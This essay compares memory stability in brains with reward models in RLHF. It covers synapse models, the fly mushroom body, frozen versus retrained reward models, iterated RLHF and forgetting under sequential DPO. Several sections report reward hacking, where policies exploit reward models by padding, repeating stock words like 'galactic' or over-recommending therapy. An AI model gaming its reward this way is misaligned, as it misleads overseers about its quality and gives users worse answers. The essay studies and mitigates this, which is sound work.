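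It is unclear how the brain weighs recent values against lasting ones. The monkeys mostly followed recent values when rewards were at stake, which suggests that the head circuit can override the tail, but lasting values guided their gaze when nothing was at stake. People's attention is likewise drawn to formerly rewarded objects, even those irrelevant to what they are doing. Reward models in an ensemble can also give different scores, but if they all learn at the same speed, those differences won't separate recent evidence from older evidence.

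This persistence is the main drawback of a stable evaluator. It resembles a habit, a response that continues whether or not its outcome is still worth having. The standard test for a habit is devaluation, in which an experimenter makes a food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and checks whether the animal still works for it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet run such a test, so what they call habitual seeking may not strictly be a habit. Extinction, in which an animal learns that a cue no longer predicts reward, does not necessarily erase the lasting value.

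A stable evaluator can still respond to change if the change comes with a context it recognises. In another experiment, monkeys chose between patterns that appeared against large landscape images, and a pattern's value depended on the landscape. The tail of the striatum, which includes the caudate tail, helped them switch choices when the scene changed unexpectedly. Lasting values can therefore depend on context, as when a tree is worth visiting only in summer. But the monkey can't use the scene to recognise a change that has never happened before.

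### Why single-speed synapses forget

A slow circuit still has to store many values in the same synapses. Synapses can grow or shrink only within a limited range, so new changes eventually erase old ones. Without that limit, each new memory could add its changes to the old ones and leave them intact.

Let an evaluator have N synapses, each either weak or strong. Each new memory has its own random pattern of weak and strong synapses, and any synapse in the wrong state switches with probability q. After t more memories, the first memory's strength relative to the random background is about

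S(t) = √N · q · (1 − q)^t

The factor √N arises because a memory's traces add up across synapses, while the random contributions of other memories partly cancel. The factor (1 − q)^t is the share of the original trace that later memories have not overwritten. If the memory is detectable until S falls to 1, its lifetime depends on q as follows.

| q | Starting strength, 1 million synapses | Lifetime in memories, 1 million synapses | Lifetime in memories, 100 million synapses |
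|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 229 | 458 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 366 | 1,132 |

With fast synapses, a hundredfold increase in their number adds only three more memories. Slow synapses retain memories longer but store each new one weakly. Choosing the best learning speed q for each number of synapses N gives memories a lifetime of about √N/2.7 and an initial strength of only 2.7. This is the stability–plasticity trade-off again, in synapses that can learn at only one speed.

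### Synapses with more than one speed

In 2005 Stefano Fusi, Patrick Drew and Larry Abbott proposed that a synapse could become harder to change without becoming stronger. In their cascade model, each synapse is either weak or strong, and each strength has a series of hidden states. A synapse in the first state switches strength easily, and each deeper state makes switching less likely. When an event would strengthen a synapse that is already strong, the synapse may move one state deeper instead. Repeated events of this kind therefore make it harder to weaken. When a synapse switches, it starts in the most changeable state of its new strength.

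Memories can last longer when synapses change at a range of speeds, even if each synapse has only one speed. If a million synapses are divided into ten equal groups with speeds (q) of 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/1,024, a new memory starts at a strength of about 100 and lasts for about 130 further memories. If all the synapses have q = 0.1, the memory starts at the same strength but lasts for only 44 further memories. The fast groups record the new memory clearly, and the slow groups retain part of it after the fast groups have overwritten it.

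In the cascade model, each synapse supports both quick changes and lasting storage. Memory strength falls roughly as a power of time rather than exponentially, and memory lifetime grows roughly with the square root of the number of synapses. Memories also don't have to start out very weak, as they do in synapses that change at a single slow rate.

Marcus Benna and Fusi improved on this in 2016 with a model that they compare to a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker is the synapse's visible strength. Learning adds or removes liquid there, and the liquid then flows between neighbours until their levels match. For a beaker k in the middle of the row,

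C(k) · du(k)/dt = g(k−1) · [u(k−1) − u(k)] − g(k) · [u(k) − u(k+1)]

where u is the level of the liquid, C is the size of the beaker, and g is the width of the tube to the next one. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before and each tube half as wide, so every step along the row is about four times slower. Ten beakers cover a range of speeds of about 260,000 to one.

Memory strength in this model falls roughly as √(N/t), where N is the number of synapses and t is the time since the memory was stored. It reaches 1 when t is close to N, so a memory's lifetime grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses.

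| Kind of synapse | Starting strength | Lifetime grows roughly with | Effect of 100 times more synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single speed, fast | High | log N | A few more memories |
| Single speed, as slow as possible | Barely detectable | √N | 10 times the lifetime |
| Cascade | High | √N | 10 times the lifetime |
| Benna–Fusi | High | Almost N | Almost 100 times the lifetime |

These figures are optimistic for a real brain because they assume that memories are random and unrelated, and that an ideal observer knows exactly which pattern to look for. A neuron that has to act on a value probably needs a much stronger signal. The models also measure time by the number of memories stored rather than in days, and researchers have not established which molecules would act as the deeper beakers.

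Liquid can also flow back. If a valued fig tree bears little fruit for a week, the level in the first beaker drops, but the deeper beakers hardly change and gradually refill it. The tree's value recovers without any new figs. This is useful if the bad week was a fluke, but if the tree is dead, the evaluator will keep drifting back toward an outdated value. A synapse that changes at several speeds can therefore produce the same kind of mistake as the caudate tail, even within a single circuit.

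### Learning speeds in the fruit fly

The fruit fly's mushroom body is a much smaller case of parallel evaluators, and researchers have mapped it in far more detail. An odour activates a sparse set of neurons called Kenyon cells. Their fibres run through a series of compartments, each with its own output neurons and dopamine supply. When dopamine reaches a compartment while the fly smells an odour, it typically weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to that compartment's output neurons. Together, the outputs push the fly toward or away from the odour. Every compartment can therefore learn about the same odour in its own synapses.

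In 2016, Yoshinori Aso and Gerald Rubin compared the compartments by using light to activate one type of dopamine neuron at a time while flies smelled an odour. The light took the place of a reward or punishment. The compartments differed in how much training they needed, how long the memory lasted, how many odours they could store and how readily they learned a new association. The γ1pedc compartment produced avoidance of the odour after brief training. Another, α3, needed repeated training, but its memory lasted for days.

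The same type of dopamine neuron could create an aversive memory if it fired after the odour, or reduce one if it fired before. A compartment's learning rule therefore includes timing as well as speed.

Natural rewards also use separate channels. Yamagata, Ichinose and colleagues (2015) found in *Distinct dopamine neurons mediate reward signals for short- and long-term memories* that sugar trains flies through two sets of dopamine neurons. One set produces a memory that fades within hours, and the other a memory that develops gradually after training. A single meal can therefore change the fly's behaviour at once and leave a lasting value without the same synapses having to do both.

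## Why are reward models usually frozen, and what does retraining on all the data achieve?

Developers usually freeze a reward model while a policy trains against it, whereas a fly's mushroom body keeps learning while the fly acts on its judgements. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes freezing as normal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on scores learned from human choices.

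### What freezing protects

RLHF often uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm with a second evaluator called the critic. The critic is a value function that learns during training to predict the reward model's scores. PPO makes an answer more probable if it scores above the critic's prediction and less probable if it scores below. Suppose the critic has learned that answers to a prompt score 2 on average. If an update to the reward model then raised all its scores for that prompt by 1, even mediocre answers would score above the prediction, and PPO would reinforce them until the critic learned the new average. Freezing the reward model avoids this by giving the critic a fixed target.

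A newer algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is less sensitive to such shifts. It has no critic and compares each answer's score with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score has no effect. A change in the ranking or spread of the scores would still affect what the policy learns.

Algorithms that reuse old experience also face the problem that their stored rewards come from an earlier version of the evaluator. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) describes a DQN that trains against a changing reward model. After every update to the reward model, the system has to rescore everything in the replay buffer.

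Freezing the reward model also makes scores comparable over time. If a frozen reward model gives Monday's policy an average score of 2.0 and Friday's 2.5 on the same prompts, the policy has moved toward what the reward model rewards. If the reward model changed on Wednesday, the extra half point might reflect a better policy or a reward model that gives higher scores to the same responses.

A network whose weights never change can't forget anything either, although it keeps its mistakes as faithfully as its good judgements.

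Finally, freezing the reward model saves computation. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes retraining the reward model after every policy update as computationally infeasible. The researchers instead retrained it after every k updates, and found that k worked well when it was large enough for the policy to finish training on one version before the next replaced it. The reward model therefore stayed frozen for long stretches even in a method meant to keep it current.

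### How a policy outruns a fixed evaluator

Freezing the reward model is a problem because the policy keeps changing. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a reward model learns from the initial policy's answers, most of which deserve low scores. Training then pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, but the reward model has seen few examples of these.

Suppose the answers in the training data have between zero and one extra unit of length, and within this range people prefer longer answers. The reward model learns to give a score of x to an answer with x extra units, while the true quality is x − x²/8. At x = 1 the score is 1 and the quality is about 0.88, so the reward model looks accurate on the training data. But the policy can raise its score indefinitely by writing longer answers. Quality peaks at 2 when x = 4 and falls back to 0 when x = 8. At x = 10 the score is 10 and the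 quality is −2.5.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied overoptimisation in 2023, using a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. *RubricArmor* (2026) summarises their result as showing that optimising a learned reward model beyond a certain point lowers the gold model's scores.

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation without using a gold model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. Both models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used to train the policy scored it higher than the other did, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit that model's quirks. The test can't detect mistakes that both models share.

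They also saw the problem more clearly in how their policies behaved. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, where examples were scarce, while their helpfulness scores were well within the range. The crowdworkers had picked the more harmful of two replies, so the comparisons contained plenty of information about what to avoid but little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would look like.

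This still happens with newer models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps against fixed reward models for clinical counselling and creative writing. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising, while the score on external benchmarks, used to estimate true quality, rose and then fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

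The remedy keeps the reward model frozen and makes corrections outside it. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and can write a new rule against one of them. A judge model then checks every answer and deducts half a point for each rule the answer breaks.

| Task | Training signal | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Average reward-model score, late in training |
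|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | Reward model and penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | Reward model and penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

New rules can't overwrite anything in the reward model, but the system can still forget. It drops a rule once none of the sampled answers breaks it, so the habit the rule targeted could return later, and the system would have to detect it again. Similarly, a DQN agent can return to dangerous behavior when falls drop out of its replay buffer.

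Another option is to keep refitting the evaluator as the policy changes. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares this with freezing, using a simple evaluator that learns from examples of good answers rather than from choices between answers. With a frozen evaluator, the policy's answers grew from 574 tokens (words or parts of words) to 1,480, although the examples averaged 532. Refitting suppressed this growth.

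### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues blamed their reward models' poor calibration at high scores on a lack of data there. They designed their weekly updates to fill this gap by keeping the earlier comparisons and adding new ones of high-scoring replies from their newest policies. They called the procedure "online" but noted that their use of the word was unusual, because they trained a new model each round instead of continuing to train the previous one.

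RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, which would narrow the data collected in the next round. Bai and colleagues partly avoided this by showing crowdworkers several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

The new comparisons were harder to judge. The final reward model ranked 74% of test pairs correctly when the replies came mostly from the earliest models, 70% when an early reward model had picked the best of several replies, and 67% when the replies came from the RLHF policies. Two good replies are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one, so the drop doesn't mean that the reward model had become worse.

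Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the iterated procedure, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison between two reward models, one trained on about 44,000 of the original comparisons and the other on about 15,000 from each of the three sets. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained against the second. Replacing two thirds of the old comparisons with newer ones had improved the policy without adding data. The experiment covered only helpfulness, and it didn't test whether the second reward model was worse at judging the older kind of reply.

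### What developers do now

Developers now rely less on reward models than they did in 2022. According to Baldo and colleagues, the standard reward for mathematics and programming is a program that checks the answer or runs tests on the code. Such a program has no learned weights to overwrite. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers use reward models or have a language model grade answers against written criteria, and policies can learn to exploit either method.

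In mid-2025, two Chinese developers described how they update evaluators while a policy trains. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the reward model of one of them, MiniMax, favoured long answers regardless of the quality of their reasoning. MiniMax tried more varied training data, deliberately misleading examples and changes to the network's design, but policies often still learned to pad their answers. It therefore monitored length during training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers got longer without improving. MiniMax's account of this step doesn't explain how it recalibrated the model, or whether anyone checked afterwards that the model's other judgements were preserved.

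Moonshot AI went further with its model Kimi K2, which judges its own answers by comparing them in pairs. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes continuously updating this judge on the policy's latest attempts at tasks with checkable answers. Moonshot hoped this would also make it better at judging subjective work, such as creative writing. That depends on whether learning to judge one kind of task helps with the other. If the two conflict, updates from mathematics could make the judge worse at assessing stories, and the description of its training includes no test for this. To limit forgetting in the policy, Moonshot mixed hand-picked examples into the policy's training, which might also protect the judge if the two share weights.

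Two accounts are too few to show what most developers do, and practice may have changed since. Researchers still experiment with frequent updates. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a reward model and a policy, both built from a 9-billion-parameter language model, are updated after each batch of choices. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from the policy's own answers during policy training.

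### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

The most straightforward alternative to freezing a reward model is to retrain it on all the data. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this systematically in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million or 160 million, small enough that they could repeat each experiment many times. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, the gold model, replaced human labellers. It chose between the policy's answers, and its scores later served as the measure of true quality.

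At the start of each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. The gold model labelled the pairs, a new reward model trained on them, and the policy trained against it for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the researchers tested the policy on 2,000 instructions it had not seen. They ran four rounds and used eight random seeds for all but one configuration. They used four seeds for the configuration that restarted the policy each round and used only the newest comparisons and the newest reward model.

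In the first round, overoptimisation was severe. Beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score collapsed and became negative. Answers were at most 256 tokens long, so at 200 nats the policy gave the tokens it sampled, on average, at least twice the probability that the initial policy gave them. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because its weight was 0.0001, so 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 points.

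Later rounds were much better. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed, and every retraining method kept the gold score positive even at high divergence. But for most methods the gains flattened after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four.

Average scores also did not show the whole problem, because two evaluators can agree on average but disagree about the highest-scoring answers, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of scores from each reward model with the distribution from the gold model. In every round, the two distributions moved closer together at first, as the policy's answers became more like those in the latest comparisons, and moved apart again once its answers went beyond the range of those comparisons.

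### Is it the age of the data or the amount?

The researchers compared three ways of choosing the reward model's training data. By the fourth round, the options were to use all 4,000 comparisons, a sample of 1,000 from all four rounds, or only the newest 1,000. Training on all the data worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling was slightly better than using only the newest comparisons.

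The winning method had four times as much data, so its success doesn't by itself show that old comparisons are very valuable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found that more training data reduces overoptimisation. The fairest test of old data is sampling versus using only the newest data, because both methods had 1,000 comparisons. The difference was small, and the newest-only method had just four seeds, fewer than the others. Training on 4,000 comparisons, all from the latest policy, would have separated the effect of the data's age from that of its amount.

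Together with Bai and colleagues' controlled experiment, this suggests that fresh comparisons help a good deal and that having more of them also helps, while keeping some old ones in a dataset of fixed size adds only a little. Keeping old comparisons could well help more if the policy's answers or the subjects of the prompts changed more between rounds.

### Combining old and new reward models

A developer could also keep the old reward models instead of the old data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights into a single network. In an invented example, one reward model from each of four rounds scores three answers, which shows how the first two methods can help or hurt.

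| Answer | Scores from rounds 1 to 4 | Newest | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded, after round 3 taught the reward model to dislike padding | 3, 3, −1, −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| In a good new style that the early models had never seen | −1, 0, 2, 2 | 2 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Insulting, a fault that has vanished from recent comparisons | −2, −2, 0, 1 | 1 | −0.75 | −2 |

The average partly restores the penalty for insults that the newest model lost, but it also brings back the older models' mistake about padding. Taking the lowest score catches both faults, but it also penalizes the good new style for as long as any old model scores it low.

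With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores was no better than using the newest model alone. Averaging the weights gave similar results, with a noticeable difference only at middling divergence. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of keeping all the data. Combining larger reward models might therefore be a real substitute for storing comparisons, though two sizes, both tiny by current standards, are weak grounds for extrapolating. Using several models' scores also requires running every model on every answer, whereas averaging the weights leaves only one model to run.

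### Where the policy starts

A better reward model didn't always fix a policy that had already overoptimised. The most reliable approach was to restart the policy from its original weights in each round. When training instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth. By then its answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones. Starting partway between the original weights and the latest ones gave steady improvement on average but could not recover the worst runs. However, restarting from the original weights discards whatever the policy had learned.

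There is also a theoretical reason the rounds might never settle. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if retraining it on the answers of a policy trained against it gives back the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees steady progress toward a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. PPO generally breaks this condition. If two styles of answer have nearly equal scores, a slight adjustment to the reward model can switch the policy from one to the other, and the next round's comparisons will then cover a different set of answers. The process may still settle, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

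Baldo and colleagues' results are another reason not to expect too much from retraining. After they retrained their reward model on the bad behaviors that their penalty system had identified, the policy still exploited the reward model.

### What the experiments leave out

Wolf and colleagues trained every reward model from the same base network, with a new, randomly initialised output layer. A reward model trained on only the newest comparisons had never learned from the old ones, so it could not forget them. The study therefore measures how much old data help a newly trained reward model, but leaves open how much new data would harm one updated from its existing weights. Bai and colleagues also trained new reward models in each round.

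*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) suggests that training on old and new data together helps. Its reward model trains on a mixture of comparisons between new and previous policies and earlier comparisons labelled by the original reward model. The policy did worse when the reward model trained on either set alone. Training on only the new comparisons also made the reward model itself slightly worse. The earlier labels came from a model rather than from people, so they could pass on its errors as well as its sound judgements.

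### The price of starting again

Full retraining requires developers to keep every prompt, answer and label. Anyone who downloads a published reward model without its training data can't retrain it this way, and a developer that has to delete users' conversations loses some of the data it needs.

Retraining on all the data also takes more computation each round. If each round adds 1,000 comparisons and training goes once through all the comparisons collected so far, round n processes 1,000n comparisons, and the total over n rounds is 500n(n + 1).

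| Rounds | Comparisons in the latest round's training | Total processed so far | Total if each round used only new data | New data as a share of the latest training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 25% |
| 12 | 12,000 | 78,000 | 12,000 | 8.3% |
| 52 | 52,000 | 1,378,000 | 52,000 | 1.9% |

After a year of weekly retraining on all the data, the developer has done more than 26 times as much reward-model training as it would have by training only on each week's new data. This may still be affordable, since human labels are expensive and training the policy also takes a lot of computation. Chaudhari and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as effective but costly and slow, even without counting this growth.

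The shrinking share of new data is harder to fix by spending more. Training on the whole pool treats old and new labels as equally true. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation they were, because the same unchanging gold model produced them all. But people change their minds. If ten rounds of labels favoured one kind of answer, it would take ten equally large rounds of opposite labels just to bring the reward model's predicted preference for it down to 50%.

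## How much do models forget when preferences are trained in sequence?

A developer can save compute by training an existing model on only the new comparisons instead of reprocessing all the old ones, but the new preferences may overwrite the old. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured this effect in an 8-billion-parameter language model. In the worst case, the model lost about two thirds of what it had learned about the earlier preference, though in the best cases the later training improved its performance on that preference.

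### The reward implied by a policy

They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual aim of RLHF, a high average reward minus a KL penalty, here with weight β and a reference policy π_ref. For any reward r, the best policy π is

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) · exp(r(answer) / β) / Z

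where Z depends only on the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(answer) = β · log[π(answer) / π_ref(answer)] + β · log Z

Any policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that the policy favours more than the reference does. Researchers call this the implicit reward. The term with Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the margin:

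margin = β · {[log π(A) − log π(B)] − [log π_ref(A) − log π_ref(B)]}

DPO puts this margin into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjusts the policy's weights directly, so one network serves as both policy and evaluator.

Suppose people prefer A to B, and the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −40 to A and −38 to B. After training, the policy assigns −37 to A and −39 to B. A's log-probability minus B's has risen by 4, from −2 to +2. With β = 0.3, the value Bhandari and colleagues used, the margin is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the implied probability that people prefer A is 77%.

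Accuracy in this study is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so it measures how often training moved the policy toward the preferred answer. The untrained model scores 50% by definition. A margin can be positive even when the policy is still more likely to write B than A, as it would be if training had moved the log-probabilities of A and B only to −39.5 and −38.5, for a margin of 0.3.

### Eight training sequences

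Bhandari and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's instruction-following model, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them, here with about 1% as many parameters as the model. Each run trained on pairs for one preference and then on pairs for another, making one pass through each set. They took two preferences from each of four datasets and trained them in both orders, for a total of eight runs.

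Second-stage training used the model from the end of the first stage as its reference, but evaluation always used the original model. If the evaluation reference had also changed, every margin would have restarted from zero at the second stage, and the test could not have measured the effect of the first stage.

| Dataset | Trained first | Trained second | Accuracy on the first preference, before and after the second stage | Average margin, before and after |
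|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 66.1% → 55.4% | 0.73 → 0.23 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 67.0% → 61.4% | 0.93 → 0.71 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 4.05 → 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 0.93 → 0.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | 95.6% → 95.9% | 14.07 → 16.93 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 67.3% → 57.4% | 0.62 → 1.23 |
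| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | Honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 8.20 → 15.11 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction-following | 82.4% → 84.1% | 5.33 → 13.11 |

HH-RLHF contains the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. In the first row, harmlessness training cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%. Accuracy fell by 10.7 points, about two-thirds of the 16.1 points that helpfulness training had added above the 50% baseline. Bhandari and colleagues call this partial rather than catastrophic forgetting because accuracy stayed above the baseline.

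Of the safety preferences, the model forgot harmlessness in PKU-SafeRLHF the least. Many of that dataset's pairs contrast a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer, which gives a very strong training signal. UltraFeedback's two preferences reward much the same answers, so training on either one also taught the model most of the other.

The study covers one model, and its description lists one random seed. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy has a sampling standard error of about 1.5 points, so the larger drops are real for this model, but the small gains may be due to chance.

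### Conflict or forgetting?

Accuracy on an earlier preference can drop for two reasons. The new preference may contradict the old one, in which case training on it would lower accuracy on the old one even in a model that had never learned it. Or training may damage what the model learned even if the two preferences don't conflict. Bhandari and colleagues' results help to separate these causes because they trained in both orders and tested both preferences after each stage. The results show how each kind of training affects a preference the model has already learned and one it has not been trained on.

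| Preference tested | Training applied | Change in accuracy if the model had learned the preference | Change in the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HH-RLHF) | Harmlessness | −10.7 points | −11.9 points |
| Harmlessness (HH-RLHF) | Helpfulness | −5.6 | −8.9 |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | Coherence | −6.0 | −4.7 |
| Coherence (HelpSteer2) | Verbosity | −9.0 | +1.2 |
| Helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmlessness | −9.9 | +1.4 |

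The drop in helpfulness on Anthropic's comparisons looks mostly like conflict, because harmlessness training reduced helpfulness about as much in a model that had never been trained on helpfulness. No pairs in the two sets had directly opposite labels, and fewer than 1% of the prompts overlapped, so the conflict must come from a general lesson the model learns, perhaps that cautious answers are better. The pattern in the last two rows looks much more like forgetting, because the later training did no harm to the original model but removed more than half of what the first stage had taught.

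The last row also has a puzzling feature, since accuracy fell while the average margin doubled. The margin against the original model is the sum of what the two stages contribute, because

log(π₂/π₀) = log(π₂/π₁) + log(π₁/π₀)

where π₀ is the original model and π₁ and π₂ are the models after each stage. Suppose helpfulness training gave two pairs margins of 0.6 each. Harmlessness training then adds 7 to one, where the more helpful answer is also safer, and subtracts 5 from the other, where it is less safe. The margins become 7.6 and −4.4. Their average has risen from 0.6 to 1.6, while accuracy has fallen from 100% to 50%. A strong new signal can therefore swamp a weak old one even if it is neutral toward it on average.

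Bhandari and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on a mix of both preferences, which would have shown how much of each loss interleaving could prevent.

### Which pairs changed

The averages don't show how much individual pairs moved in both directions. Bhandari and colleagues calculated a second margin for each pair, the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. This margin uses no reference model and corrects for the answers' lengths. In the run with the largest loss of helpfulness, it still rose for 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs.

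They also sorted the pairs into quarters by their margins after the first stage. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on Anthropic's comparisons, margins in the highest quarter fell by 0.093 on average, while the lowest quarter lost nothing. Some of this may be regression to the mean, since pairs picked for unusually high margins tend to fall back after almost any change. Regression to the mean can't explain the UltraFeedback results, where the highest quarter gained the most, 0.805 in one order and 1.027 in the other, compared with 0.106 and 0.019 for the lowest.

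How much a model appears to forget also depends on the measure. After coherence training, accuracy on verbosity fell by 6 points, yet the length-corrected margin rose for 60.9% of the pairs. Correcting for length probably makes a large difference when the tested preference is for longer answers.

### Losses without opposing gradients

If training on one pair changes the judgement of another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients, forgetting should be worst where the gradients point in opposite directions. To check this, Bhandari and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient on the new pairs and the gradient on a fixed batch of old ones during the second stage. The cosine is −1 for opposite directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and 1 for the same direction. The averages for the eight runs lay between −0.007 and +0.028, so the gradients were almost perpendicular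 on average, even in the runs with a lot of forgetting.

By a rough calculation, the simple account predicts far less forgetting than occurred in the worst run. If the two gradients have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.007, raising the new margin by 1 should lower the old one by about 0.007. In that run, the harmlessness margin rose by 0.97 and the helpfulness margin fell by 0.50, about 70 times the predicted drop.

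Noise might explain part of the gap. A gradient calculated on a small batch reflects the peculiarities of those examples as well as the preference they share. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) note in *Simple Recipe Works* that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The noise in two batches therefore adds to the length of both gradients but little to their inner product. If the preference accounted for a tenth of each gradient's length, the gradients for two completely opposed preferences would have a measured cosine of only −0.01. Over hundreds of steps, the noise would largely average out while the opposition accumulated.

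Curvature is another possible explanation, since the inner product is reliable only for small steps. If the first stage ended near a minimum of its own loss, the gradient of that loss would be close to zero, but the second stage could still raise the loss by moving the weights away from that minimum.

Bhandari and colleagues favour indirect explanations, such as drift and unequal signal strength, over direct opposition. They call the evidence suggestive, partly because they measured gradients only for the LoRA weights. Still, the evidence means that nearly perpendicular gradients do not guarantee that old preferences will be preserved.

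### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

DPO trains a model on a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning usually trains it on answers it has just written. Several researchers have argued that learning from these new answers protects old abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers from another source. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty.

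Any method forgets little if it barely trains, so the study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, improving the new skill substantially weakened the old ones, most of all in mathematics.

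Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning tends to find one near the starting point. They illustrated this with a small network that had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network initially gives 40% to "4", 10% to "2" and 50% to odd digits. Rewarding every even answer can move it to 80% on "4" and 20% on "2", which keeps the original 4:1 ratio. A supervised label of "2" pushes it toward 100% on "2". Both solutions are perfectly accurate, but the first has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the starting point, compared with 2.30 nats for the second.

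KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across methods in this toy task, and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the weights was a much poorer predictor. Supervised training could beat reinforcement learning if the researchers chose labels that kept the divergence as small as possible. The advantage therefore seems to come from the answers a model trains on, and reinforcement learning is just a convenient way to get suitable ones.

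### Pretrained robot models

Hu and colleagues found even less forgetting in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They trained these models on one simulated task after another, using GRPO and LoRA, with no access to earlier tasks. On three sets of tasks, average forgetting was 0.3, 1.0 and −2.4 percentage points, where a negative figure means that performance on old tasks improved. Final success rates were within 5 percentage points of those of models trained on all the tasks at once.

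They then removed one ingredient at a time on one set of tasks.

| Training | Average forgetting | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained model, reinforcement learning and LoRA | 0.3 points | 81.2% |
| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 78.7 | 29.9% |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 40.9 | 7.3% |
| A small pretrained policy with 12 million parameters | 11.4 | 13.1% |

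The small policy's figure probably understates its tendency to forget, since a policy that rarely succeeds has little to forget. The result without LoRA is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that reinforcement learning protects old skills by itself. LoRA may protect them largely by keeping changes small, since by one measure full training changed the weights about nine times as much as standard LoRA did. Restricting updates to a few directions doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because a version that allowed updates of much higher rank forgot only 0.6 points.

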